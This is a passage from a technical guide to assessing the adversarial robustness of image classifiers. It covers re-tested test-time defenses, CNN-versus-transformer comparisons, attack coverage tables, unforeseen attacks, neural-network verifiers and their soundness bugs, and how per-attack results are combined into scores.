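Purification is one kind of adaptive test-time defense. These defenses alter either the image or the model by running an optimization on each new input before giving an answer. They are called adaptive because they adapt to the input, unlike adaptive attacks, which adapt to the defense. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine of them. The table covers the seven that the paper describes in detail and tested on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 levels. The last column gives the underlying model's robust accuracy without the defense.

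| Defense | Slowdown | Reported | Re-measured | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Raising the loss for all classes | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversary | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Self-supervised purification | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| AID-purifier | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive purification | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
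| Score-based purification | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Four of these defenses scored lower than the models they were supposed to protect. Some of the losses are only one or two points, so it is safer to conclude that those defenses add nothing. Score-based purification helped an undefended model, but the model still scored well below one with ordinary adversarial training.

The anti-adversary defense nudges each image to make the classifier more confident in the label it has already chosen. This almost never changes the label, even when the label is wrong, but it does flatten the confidence values that PGD and Square Attack rely on. Under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted labels, the model scored 66.6% with or without the defense.

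The neural ODE result depended on a detail of AutoAttack's software. The defense's designers had made adversarial examples on the underlying model and tried them on the defended one. But AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails or the model already misclassifies the image. Since the underlying model was fairly robust, many of the supposed adversarial examples were unaltered images. Accuracy was 60.9% on this set. Transferring the highest-loss images from APGD instead, including those that had not fooled the underlying model, lowered it to 52.2%. AutoAttack's default is harmless when a tester attacks one fixed model, which is what AutoAttack was built for.

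The slowdown can itself make attacks unequal in strength. If a defense takes 500 times as long to answer, a tester with a fixed amount of computer time can run only 1/500 as many attack steps against it. Limiting queries instead of time avoids that bias, but testing the slower defense then takes 500 times as much computer time.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues recommend attacking the underlying model first and transferring the results to the defended one, then using black-box attacks to check that the defense improves on the underlying model at all. Next, they recommend white-box attacks on the complete defense. If the gradients fail, they advise trying several approximations, not just the one that ignores the defense. Against self-supervised purification, for example, they averaged the gradients from every intermediate image, which lowered the score to 3.7%.

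### Comparing convolutional networks with transformers

Scores from equally strong attacks still aren't comparable if the models differ in other ways, as comparisons between the two main families of image classifier show. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, while a vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others. Around 2021, several papers reported that transformers were more robust.

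Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that those papers had compared models of different sizes, typically a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters and a transformer with about 86 million. The models also differed in training data, number of training rounds and image augmentation (random alterations to the training pictures). The team instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, and trained each for 100 rounds on ImageNet. Both reached about 77% clean accuracy.

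Without adversarial training, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of both ResNet-50 and DeiT-S to 0% at a budget of 4/255. With adversarial training, DeiT-S had 35.5% robust accuracy and ResNet-50 had 26.4%. The gap came from their activation functions, which determine how each neuron responds to its input. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, while DeiT-S uses GELU, a smooth curve. When the team changed only ResNet-50's activation function, from ReLU to GELU, it also reached 35.5%.

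An attack that pastes textured patches onto the picture gave a similar result. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, but adding two of DeiT-S's augmentation methods to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy to 52.4%.

Training both models identically would not have settled which architecture is more robust. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with the convolutional network's recipe, its accuracy under 100-step PGD fell by 8.4 points, and when they applied the transformer's optimizer to ResNet-50, training collapsed. Their main result therefore comes closer to showing which architecture is more robust when each has a recipe that suits it than which is more robust under one shared recipe. The result is strong evidence against the earlier comparisons, but it rests on one pair of models and a low-compute form of adversarial training that used single-step attacks.

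More recent figures from Kassis and colleagues show that the size of a gap can also depend on the scoring rule. They tested DiffPure with two ImageNet classifiers. When an image had to be classified correctly after all eight purifications, DeiT-S scored 21.1% and the convolutional WideResNet-50-2 scored 12.1%. Under majority vote, they scored 32.8% and 29.7%, which narrowed the gap from nine points to about three. The team was testing the purifier and did not match the classifiers' training, so neither gap measures the effect of architecture. But the results do show that a purifier's robust accuracy depends on the classifier behind it.

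An assessor should make the same checks before accepting any proxy metric or ranking of architectures, including Canary's. RDI, for instance, has been a promising shortcut only for convolutional networks, and Talluri points out that nobody has shown it works for transformers, which represent images differently.

### A fixed test or an adaptive one

The demand for comparable scores conflicts with the demand for equally strong attacks. A fixed test such as AutoAttack applies the same attacks to every model. Anyone can rerun it, and the score doesn't depend on how hard a defense's designers tried to break their own work. A fixed test is also more likely to be carried out. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe an earlier site, RobustML, that relied entirely on outsiders to submit evaluations, and too few did for it to give a full picture of the field.

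But HART's results on the two kinds of spiking neuron show how much the strength of one attack can vary between models. In the study of nine test-time defenses, the most effective attack differed from case to case. Designers can also adjust a defense until a fixed test such as AutoAttack fails to break it. An adaptive attack addresses both problems, but its result partly depends on the attacker's skill and patience. Suppose defense A keeps 55% accuracy under AutoAttack and defense B keeps 53%, and an expert then spends a month on A and lowers it to 50%. If nobody has tried the same with B, ranking the defenses by the lowest accuracy found for each puts B ahead only because it got less attention.

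RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry and also lists the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved. It flags an entry when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. In the 2021 version of the paper, the two listed accuracies differed by at most 0.06 points for the top three CIFAR-10 models. The designers of the one model then flagged had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered it to 7.4%. AutoAttack had therefore exposed most of the overestimate, and the flag showed that the model needed further testing.

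This arrangement works well for models that meet RobustBench's conditions, and ranking them by the fixed test is reasonable as long as the second column stays close to the first. For the systems those conditions exclude, it makes more sense to standardize the effort than the attack. Testers can agree on a set of gradient approximations, a number of queries and a rule for random draws, run the whole set on every model, and count an image as broken if any attack succeeds. The spiking-network testers who try a whole set of surrogates already work this way. The set will still miss weaknesses nobody has thought of, so a new type of defense needs its own adaptive attack before its score belongs in the same table as the others.

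## Checking which attacks, threat models and defenses are covered

A set of attacks can be strong and suit every model in a comparison but still leave out whole kinds of attacker. Such omissions are easiest to see in a table that compares the tests in a report with the attackers, changes and defenses its claim covers.

### Why the number of attacks is a poor guide

Reports often include the number of attacks tested, but that number depends on how people count. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* gives a total of 15, while its table of methods has 12 rows. Three of the methods (FGSM, BIM and MIM) are used as both white-box and transfer attacks, and counting them twice would explain the difference.

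Those three are also closely related. BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats FGSM's step many times. MIM, the momentum iterative method, is BIM with each step keeping some of the direction of earlier steps. PGD is BIM with a random start. A defense that flattens the gradient will stop all four, so running all of them protects a tester from that mistake little more than running one does.

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly. Ten variants of PGD each cause it to misclassify about 300 of those 900, but mostly the same ones, so together they succeed on only 320. An eleventh attack, which rotates the image, has the lowest success rate. It succeeds on 200 images, but 150 of those had survived every PGD variant. The first PGD variant leaves about 600 images correctly classified, the other nine reduce that to 580, and adding the rotation attack reduces it to 430.

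For each attack, an assessor with per-image results can count the images that only that attack broke. The count varies by model, as it does for Square Attack on the two TRADES networks, so an attack that adds nothing on one network may still be worth keeping.

### Drawing up a coverage table

Evaluations differ along at least seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Values to look for | What a gap can hide |
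|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | White-box, transfer, confidence values, labels only | Masked gradients |
| Distance measure | $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$, $\ell_0$, perceptual distances | Robustness to one distance only |
| Budget | Several sizes, from negligible to overwhelming | Rankings that reverse as the budget grows |
| Search method | Gradient, minimum-norm, random search | A flaw that stops one family of searches |
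| Type of change | Pixel values, spatial (moving pixels), semantic (color, weather) | Failures outside the distance limits |
| Dataset | Small and large images, other domains | Results that hold for one dataset |
| Defense family | Robust training, input transformation, randomization, ensembles, certified defenses | Attacks that work on one family only |

The perturbation budget matters in practice as well as in constructed examples. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* found that changing the budget or the number of attack steps could change which of two defenses was more robust to the same attack.

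Nobody can fill the complete grid. Four levels of knowledge, five kinds of change, three budgets, three search methods, two datasets and five defense families already make 1,800 combinations. It is more practical to look at two dimensions at a time:

1. Write down the claim, including anything it rules out.
2. Pick two dimensions that the claim leaves open, and use one for the rows and the other for the columns.
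3. Enter every attack in the cells for which the report describes a test.
4. For each empty cell, decide whether the claim includes it. If so, either someone has to run the missing test or the claim has to shrink.

Applied to the methods that *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* lists, this gives the following table. The numbers are counts of attacks.

| Attacker's knowledge | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ or $\ell_0$ | Spatial | Semantic |
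|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transfer | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence values | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Labels only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Thirteen of the 20 cells are empty. Twelve are in the three right-hand columns, which the paper explicitly excludes by covering only $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$. These gaps are a problem only if a reader takes the results to measure robustness in general. The other empty cell, label-only attacks under $\ell_\infty$, is within the paper's stated scope, and it matters because masked gradients may have inflated the white-box scores. Running RayS, the label-only attack that exposed the anti-adversary defense, would fill this cell today.

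Coverage is better across defense families and datasets. The paper's 16 models cover nine of the ten combinations of five families and two datasets, and only an ensemble defense on ImageNet is missing.

A filled cell may still contain a weak test. Croce and colleagues, who designed RobustBench, criticize this evaluation for leaving out some of the best attacks and defenses. In a few cases, despite its breadth, it also measured higher robustness than the defenses' own papers had reported, which made its upper bound looser than the published one. They also warn against testing attacks on too few models. For years, researchers tried new $\ell_\infty$ attacks on the same public networks, one pair for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, so some attacks may by now fit those networks better than other networks.

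### Nine types of attack at twenty strengths

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) compare defenses across many types of attack in the *MultiRobustBench* leaderboard. They tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, which makes 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations. Three types limit the size of the change in $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ distance. Of the other six, one shifts colors, one moves pixels slightly (StAdv), one warps the image (elastic), two alter its compressed JPEG form under different limits, and one limits the change in LPIPS, a perceptual distance meant to match human judgments of similarity better than $\ell_p$ distances do.

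Raw accuracies under such different attacks are hard to combine, because some attacks are much harder to resist than others. Dai and colleagues therefore compare each model with a specialist. For every attack $P$ they train a ResNet-18 network against $P$ itself and record its accuracy, $acc^*(P)$. A model $h$ then gets two competitiveness ratios:

$$CR_{avg} = 100 \times \text{mean}_P \frac{acc(h,P)}{acc^*(P)}, \qquad CR_{worst} = 100 \times \min_P \frac{acc(h,P)}{acc^*(P)}.$$

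If a model has 30% accuracy under an attack and the specialist has 60%, the model's ratio for that attack is 50. The best average ratio on the leaderboard was 67.76, and the best worst-case ratio was 3.30.

The second figure supports the paper's main finding, that every model did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. The specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a ratio of 3.30 means the model's accuracy is at most 3.3%, while guessing among ten classes gives 10%. Guessing does better because it ignores the image, so an attack on the image cannot affect it. Overly strong attacks cannot fully explain the result, because an attack that destroyed the image would have made the specialist fail too, and the ratio would not be so low.

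Spatial attacks did the most damage. The highest average ratio for any model was 38.48 on elastic attacks and 50.35 on StAdv, and neither of the models with these scores was among the top three overall. In a separate experiment, longer LPIPS-based training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case one. Only elastic attacks caused this decline, so an evaluation without spatial attacks would have shown steady improvement.

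A third measure, the stability constant, is less convincing. It is meant to show whether accuracy collapses when an attack is slightly harder than those the designers prepared for. It is the largest change in accuracy per unit of difficulty between two attacks of nearly equal difficulty, one of which the designers knew. Lower is better, and the model with the best average ratio scored 1,901 while another scored 1.75. But the first model had trained on 8.84% of the attack set and the second on only 0.55%, so the first had many more pairs in which a large change could appear.

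MultiRobustBench covers a very broad range of types and strengths of change, but it also has gaps. It uses only one dataset, because the tests would take too much computation on ImageNet, and all 16 defenses change how the model is trained. Nearly all the attacks are white-box. For the three ordinary distances, Dai and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's gradient methods and, to save time, left out Square Attack, the component that exposed masking in TRADES.

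### Attacks that the designers did not expect

None of the 16 models had trained on every attack in the test. In Dai and colleagues' terms, a designer has full knowledge when allowed to use all the attacks that will occur, partial knowledge when given only some of them, and no knowledge when none of the attacks available to the designer will occur. Most robustness papers report the full-knowledge case, which is the easiest.

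Attackers have no reason to keep to a benchmark's threat model. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) mentions online advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. To imitate this, the paper introduces four attacks that optimize simulated fog, simulated snow, a striped noise pattern called Gabor noise, or the image's JPEG coefficients. The optimization matters because random fog barely affected the paper's classifiers, while fog shaped by the attack caused confident errors. A test with random snow or blur therefore doesn't count as coverage of semantic attacks.

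They trained 48 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and scored each one on the four new attacks plus an elastic and an $\ell_1$ attack. As in MultiRobustBench, the score compares a model with specialists, here over six strengths of each attack. The strengths have to cover a wide range, since one model trained against $\ell_2$ changes seemed to resist weak elastic attacks but failed against stronger ones.

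The results for models with $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training show how a single-distance test can mislead.

| $\ell_\infty$ training budget | Clean accuracy | Score on $\ell_\infty$ | Mean score on the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Raising the training budget from 4 to 16 increased the $\ell_\infty$ score by 17 points but reduced the unforeseen score by almost five. Someone choosing by the usual $\ell_\infty$ score would have picked the model with budget 16, despite its lower clean accuracy and weaker protection against unforeseen attacks. Training against $\ell_2$ changes gave a higher unforeseen score, 50.7 at best.

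This seems to contradict *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, which found that the robustness of adversarially trained models carries over to threat models they did not train for. The findings probably differ because that paper tested only $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ threat models. In Kang and colleagues' data, too, robustness carried over well from $\ell_\infty$ to $\ell_2$, where the model with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4 scored 73.6, but it carried over much less well to fog and warping.

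Kaufmann and colleagues' later version of the paper has eighteen new attacks outside the usual distances. It also concludes that existing measures do not capture robustness to unforeseen attacks, and adds that some alternative training strategies beat the standard ones. Once the code for a set of unforeseen attacks is public, however, a designer can train against them. Kang and colleagues ask people not to do this, and a score on their test means little if the designer did. An assessor should ask for a list of every attack used in training and in choosing the final model.

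### Attacks that arrive one after another

A deployed model may face a new attack every few months, and its owner can update it each time. Sihui Dai, the first author of *MultiRobustBench*, and other colleagues studied this situation in a 2025 paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. By Talluri's account, their method, continual robust training, keeps training a model as new attacks appear, with a penalty based on the model's raw output scores. In tests on more than 100 combinations of attacks, it helped models stay robust to earlier attacks. It gives no guarantee against types of attack that the training did not cover.

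An evaluation of such a model should track its accuracy over time. Suppose a model starts with 50% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 10% under new elastic attacks, and an update against elastic attacks changes these to 42% and 40%. Reporting only the results for elastic attacks would show a gain of 30 points but miss the eight-point loss under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The evaluation should also report the 10%, because that was the model's accuracy under elastic attacks from when they appeared until the update. A final score leaves out that period, which may be when most of the harm happens.

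### Completeness depends on the claim

Whether an empty cell matters depends on what someone wants to conclude. Suppose the claim is that a particular CIFAR-10 network keeps 50% accuracy against white-box attackers who may change each pixel by up to eight levels. A complete test needs only one network, dataset, distance and budget, but its searches must be strong and varied, and must include an adaptive attack if the network has an unusual defense. It doesn't need to include fog. AutoAttack is more complete than MultiRobustBench for this claim because it includes a search that needs no gradients.

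The claim that a training method makes image classifiers robust is much broader. Testing it requires several datasets and architectures, and every type of input change that readers will take "robust" to include. MultiRobustBench's 180 attacks are not enough, because they all use CIFAR-10.

No finite list of attacks can show that a model resists every change that preserves an image's content. A model that withstands every attack on a list could be altered to answer "cat" whenever a certain faint pattern appears in one corner, and it would still pass unless one of the attacks happened to produce that pattern. Adding the pattern to the list would not solve the problem, because the model could be altered to respond to a different one. Dai and colleagues describe the space of such attacks as infinite and treat their nine types as a selection from it. A careful report therefore names the attacks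 used and the date, and limits its conclusion to those attacks.

### What a proof adds

Formal verification can close part of this gap. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network gives the right answer for every input in a stated region, such as all images within $\epsilon$ of a given photograph. A valid proof rules out every adversarial example in that region, so it covers all search methods, including those nobody has invented yet, and all levels of attacker knowledge.

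The share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a proof is its certified accuracy. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and attacks provide the upper bound:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le RA(\epsilon) \le \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Both bounds can be calculated from figures in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on an annual contest between verifiers. The designer of one benchmark ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on 10,000 images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The result for each image was a proof, an error or a timeout. If every image that timed out has an adversarial example, the true robust accuracy equals the certified accuracy. If none does, it is higher by the share of images that timed out.

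| Dataset and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Network | Proved robust | Timeouts | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6–35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8–30.2% |
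| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4–32.4% |

At a budget of 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's. But their ranges overlap, so the wide network may be more robust and just harder to verify. Certified accuracy depends partly on how well the verifier works on a given network, just as robust accuracy depends partly on how well the attack works on it.

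Such narrow ranges come with lower accuracy on unaltered images. The designer trained all six networks with a method that makes proofs easier, and at 8/255 the standard one classifies only 57.2% of these images correctly. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, intended for the same budget, classifies 87.3% correctly.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A complete verifier always determines eventually whether an adversarial example exists, but its answer is reliable only if it is also sound, meaning that it never reports a proof of robustness when there is an adversarial example. An unsound verifier can give false assurance, while a sound but incomplete one only fails to answer sometimes.

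Many verifiers start from the range of each pixel, compute the range of each neuron layer by layer, and end with a lower bound on the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. If the bound is above zero, no input within the pixel ranges can change the predicted class. Suppose the input is one number $x$ between 0 and 1, two neurons $a$ and $b$ both equal $x$, and the margin is $0.6 + a - b$. The real margin is always 0.6. But a verifier that tracks only ranges doesn't record that $a$ and $b$ are equal, so it computes a lower bound of $0.6 + 0 - 1 = -0.4$ and cannot give a proof. The method is therefore sound, because any proof it gives is correct, but incomplete, because it cannot prove some true cases such as this one.

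Splitting the problem at $x = 0.5$ completes the proof, because the limit is positive on both halves. It is $0.6 + 0 - 0.5 = 0.1$ for $x$ between 0 and 0.5, and $0.6 + 0.5 - 1 = 0.1$ for $x$ between 0.5 and 1. Repeated splitting, called branch and bound, can make a verifier complete, but every split can double the work. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026 combine branch and bound with a tighter way of computing the limits, and run on graphics processors.

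One contestant, SobolBox, is deliberately unsound. It searches for the network's most extreme outputs and reports the property as verified if none of them violates it. Its developer describes such answers as high-confidence, but they rest on a failure to find a counterexample, as ordinary robust accuracy does.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Ladner and colleagues compared 13 tools. The largest image classifier was VGG16, with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Most robustness claims require more, because they concern changes to the whole image for thousands of images, while these 18 properties range from changes to a single pixel up to changes to the whole image. On two CIFAR-100 networks with up to 3.8 million parameters, the same tool settled 160 of 200 cases within 100 seconds each, 127 with a proof and 33 with a counterexample. The benchmark's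 designers had removed the easiest cases, so the tool would probably have settled a larger share of a random sample. The best tool settled 38 of 60 cases that were drawn from the six networks in the table above and chosen to span a range of difficulty.

Architecture matters as much as size. Three traffic-sign networks that compute with values of +1 and −1 have under two million parameters each, yet no tool proved any of their 45 properties. α,β-CROWN did find counterexamples to 36 of them. The networks in the vision transformer benchmark have only two or three layers and under 80,000 parameters.

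The regions that verifiers check can also be very small. Verifiers can handle changes beyond the usual distances, and one benchmark covers movements of a robot's camera, with shifts on the order of a hundredth of a millimeter. An assessor who reads that a network is "verified against camera motion" needs to know how small those shifts are.

### Bugs in the verifiers

A proof can be wrong if the program that produced it is unsound. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in the vision-transformer benchmark. No other tool found a counterexample, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of the Marabou developers' use of an outside solver.

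Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) designed *SoundnessBench* to catch such errors. They trained 26 small networks to make mistakes at chosen points within the budget and to answer correctly at the other points an attack tried. Verifiers usually try a quick attack before attempting a proof, so an easily found mistake would not test the proof code. The team therefore kept only the 206 planted mistakes that both AutoAttack and PGD (1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each) failed to find. A verifier that claims to prove robustness in any of these cases is wrong.

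Three established verifiers gave false proofs. On one network with nine planted examples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each falsely verified all nine in one of their modes. The error came from a software library that both use, which treated the windows in an averaging layer as if they never overlapped and gave wrong results without warning when they did. Its developers have fixed it. The 2023 version of Marabou falsely verified 19 of 20 cases on two vision transformers and all ten on another network, for reasons that remain unclear.

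The other tools made no false claims, but this is limited evidence that they are correct, since a verifier that runs out of time on every hard case never makes one. The networks are also tiny, with at most 75 input values. The 206 examples also show that attacks can miss mistakes. On the two networks where the team measured the distance, the planted mistakes were on average less than 0.001 away from inputs that the network classified correctly, and five million PGD steps had missed them. Ordinary networks may not contain mistakes this well hidden, but a failed attack cannot rule them out.

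The competition has since adopted a version of the test. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every case had a counterexample, so a contestant who knew this could have answered correctly without analysis. The 2026 edition also included cases that several tools proved. NeuralSAT received eight penalties in that edition and α,β-CROWN received one, although a penalty can also mean that a tool reported a counterexample but failed to supply a valid one.

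The vision-transformer benchmark still has no such safeguard. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the next best tool reported 123. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. ACT may be better at verifying transformers, but an assessor should treat the extra 77 proofs as unconfirmed.

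Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one in use, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while computers round. A result very close to the decision boundary can therefore depend on the software that runs the network. One remedy for faulty verifiers is to have them output each proof in a form that a separate, simpler program can check. Some researchers have built tools that do this, and the organizers eventually want to require it of every contestant.

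## Checking how results are combined into a score

Even when an evaluation uses strong attacks with good coverage, its score can be misleading, because evaluators usually have to combine many results into one number. Each way of combining them corresponds to a different attacker.

### Three scores from the same results

Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly, and a tester runs three attacks on each image at the same budget. Attack A breaks images 1 to 4, attack B breaks images 3 to 6, and attack C breaks image 7.

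| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over attacks | average of 60%, 60% and 90% | 70% |
| Strongest single attack | lowest of 60%, 60% and 90% | 60% |
| Per-image worst case | images 8, 9 and 10 survive all three | 30% |

The mean is the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks one of the three attacks at random for each image and gets no second try. The strongest-attack score is the accuracy against an attacker who must use the same attack on every image. The per-image score is the accuracy against one who tries all three on each image and keeps whichever works. The tester already has adversarial examples for seven of the ten images, so robust accuracy is at most 30%.

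The three scores always come in this order. Let $s(x,a)$ be 1 if the model classifies image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{mean}_x \min_a s(x,a) \;\le\; \min_a \text{mean}_x\, s(x,a) \;\le\; \text{mean}_a\, \text{mean}_x\, s(x,a).$$

Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, then averaging over images. Many evaluations instead compute accuracy under each attack and report the lowest. MultiRobustBench's worst-case ratio also averages over images before taking the minimum over attacks. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, shows how much the two scores can differ. If each of 100 attacks fools the model on a different one of 100 images, accuracy is 99% under the strongest attack, but 0% if the model must classify an image correctly under every attack.

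The gap is much smaller when attacks break mostly the same images. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports on a CIFAR-10 network trained against three kinds of change. Its accuracy was 48.0% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 64.3% under $\ell_2$ and 53.0% under $\ell_1$, which gives a mean of 55.1%. The network classified 47.0% of the images correctly under all three, so only 1% were classified correctly under the $\ell_\infty$ attacks but misclassified under at least one of the others.

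If a report gives only the accuracy under each attack, an assessor can still work out limits on the share of images classified correctly under every attack. In the ten-image example, the failure rates of 40%, 40% and 10% add up to 90%, so that share is at least 10%. It is at most 60%, because a single attack causes failures on 40% of the images. A more precise figure requires the results for each image.

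Per-image scoring can also save time, because the tester can skip images that an earlier attack has broken. Here A runs on ten images, B on the remaining six and C on the remaining four, which makes 20 runs instead of 30. But B then breaks only two images, so it looks weaker than it is. A tester who wants to compare attacks for signs of gradient masking still needs to run every attack on every image.

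### How the list of attacks changes a mean

Adding a fourth attack that never succeeds would raise the mean in the example from 70% to 77.5% but leave the other two scores unchanged. A designer could improve a defense's average just by testing it against more weak attacks. Carlini criticized DEEPSEC partly for averaging over attacks.

The effect is large enough to change a ranking. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* gives the accuracy of eight CIFAR-10 networks under 11 attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 levels. It doesn't average these accuracies, but the table below gives averages for four of the networks. Random self-ensemble adds noise inside the network and averages the predictions. Convex is a training method that makes robustness easier to prove.

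| Network | Mean over 11 attacks | Strongest single attack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 64.8% | 55.8% |
| Random self-ensemble | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| Convex | 43.8% | 32.9% |
| No defense | 28.1% | 0.0% |

Random self-ensemble's mean accuracy is seven points higher than Convex's, but its accuracy under the strongest attack is nine points lower. Much of its advantage in the mean comes from NES and SPSA, two black-box attacks that estimate gradients from the model's confidence values. It kept about 79% accuracy under both, probably because its random predictions made those estimates useless. Attacks that didn't work properly thus raise the defense's mean. The undefended network averages 28%, even though six of the 11 attacks reduced its accuracy to zero.

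### When an average is legitimate

If a mean over attacks is used to forecast accuracy against a known mix of attackers who don't adapt, its weights should match how often each attack occurs. If 80% of the attacks on a service are type C, 10% are type A and 10% are type B, the expected accuracy in the ten-image example is 84%. The forecast no longer holds once attackers notice that A works better than C and switch to it.

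The per-image score can be too pessimistic for some threat models, because it assumes that the attacker can find out which attack works on which image. Goodfellow discusses attackers who have too little time to try everything, or who can't query the model at all. Attackers who can't query the model could run several attacks against their own models and submit the altered image that fools the most of them. If they know that A and B are the strongest attacks, they should be able to hold the model's score to somewhere between 30% and 60%. Banning accounts that seem to be experimenting doesn't justify a higher score against white-box attackers, because they can experiment on their own copy of the model.

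For randomized models, Goodfellow suggests choosing the altered image that does best on average over several calls to the model. The tester should then score that image on new calls, so that a lucky draw doesn't count as a success.

### Robustness curves

Reporting accuracy at one budget also reduces many results to one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* recommends two curves instead.

The first plots accuracy against the perturbation budget. With a minimum-norm attack, the tester finds the smallest successful change to each image once, then counts, for each budget, the images that need a larger change. With a fixed-budget attack, the tester searches for the smallest successful budget for each image by repeatedly halving the range of possible budgets. This search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. An adversarial example found at one budget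 remains valid at larger ones, but the attack may fail to find it again, so the tester should save every successful example.

Two of the networks in the table above have curves that cross:

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Random self-ensemble | Convex |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered images) | 86.1% | 66.3% |
| 8 levels (BIM attack) | 23.5% | 34.3% |

Random self-ensemble starts 20 points ahead of Convex and ends 11 points behind. The median smallest perturbation under BIM was about 4.6 levels for random self-ensemble and 4.1 for Convex, so the curves probably cross between 5 and 8 levels. Testers using budgets of 4 and 8 would therefore rank the two networks in opposite orders.

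The paper's own example is less troubling. TRADES was more accurate than PGD-based adversarial training at a budget of about 13 levels but less accurate at about 38. Both networks' designers aimed for robustness at 8 levels, so the curves cross far outside what they claimed. A crossing matters if the threat model doesn't fix the budget or if the curves cross close to the stated budget. If there is a good reason for a particular budget, accuracy at that budget should decide the ranking, and the rest of the curve is useful mainly for finding faults in the attack.

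The second curve keeps the budget fixed and plots accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. The paper counts a defense whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps as more resistant than one whose accuracy falls to zero after 10. That difference matters when a service limits queries, but a white-box attacker can easily run 100 steps, so the more resistant defense offers little extra protection there.

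A curve that is still falling at its right-hand end shows that the attack hadn't finished, but a flat one is harder to interpret. Random self-ensemble still had 79.7% accuracy when NES reached its limit of 20,000 queries, but BIM reduced its accuracy to 23.5%. NES had therefore stalled while there were still many adversarial examples to find.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is a more elaborate way to combine results. Psychologists developed it for exams, where a raw count of correct answers ignores that some questions are harder or more informative than others. *CANARY* uses IRT to turn attack measurements into robustness scores. It treats the models as test takers, the measurements as questions, and resisting an attack as a correct answer.

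In the two-parameter version, the probability that model $i$ resists attack $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, in this case its robustness. The attack's difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of resisting it, and its discrimination $a_j$ sets how sharply the attack separates models above that point from models below it. For an attack with difficulty 0, models with abilities of −1 and 1 resist with probabilities of 27% and 73% if the discrimination is 1, and 5% and 95% if it is 3.

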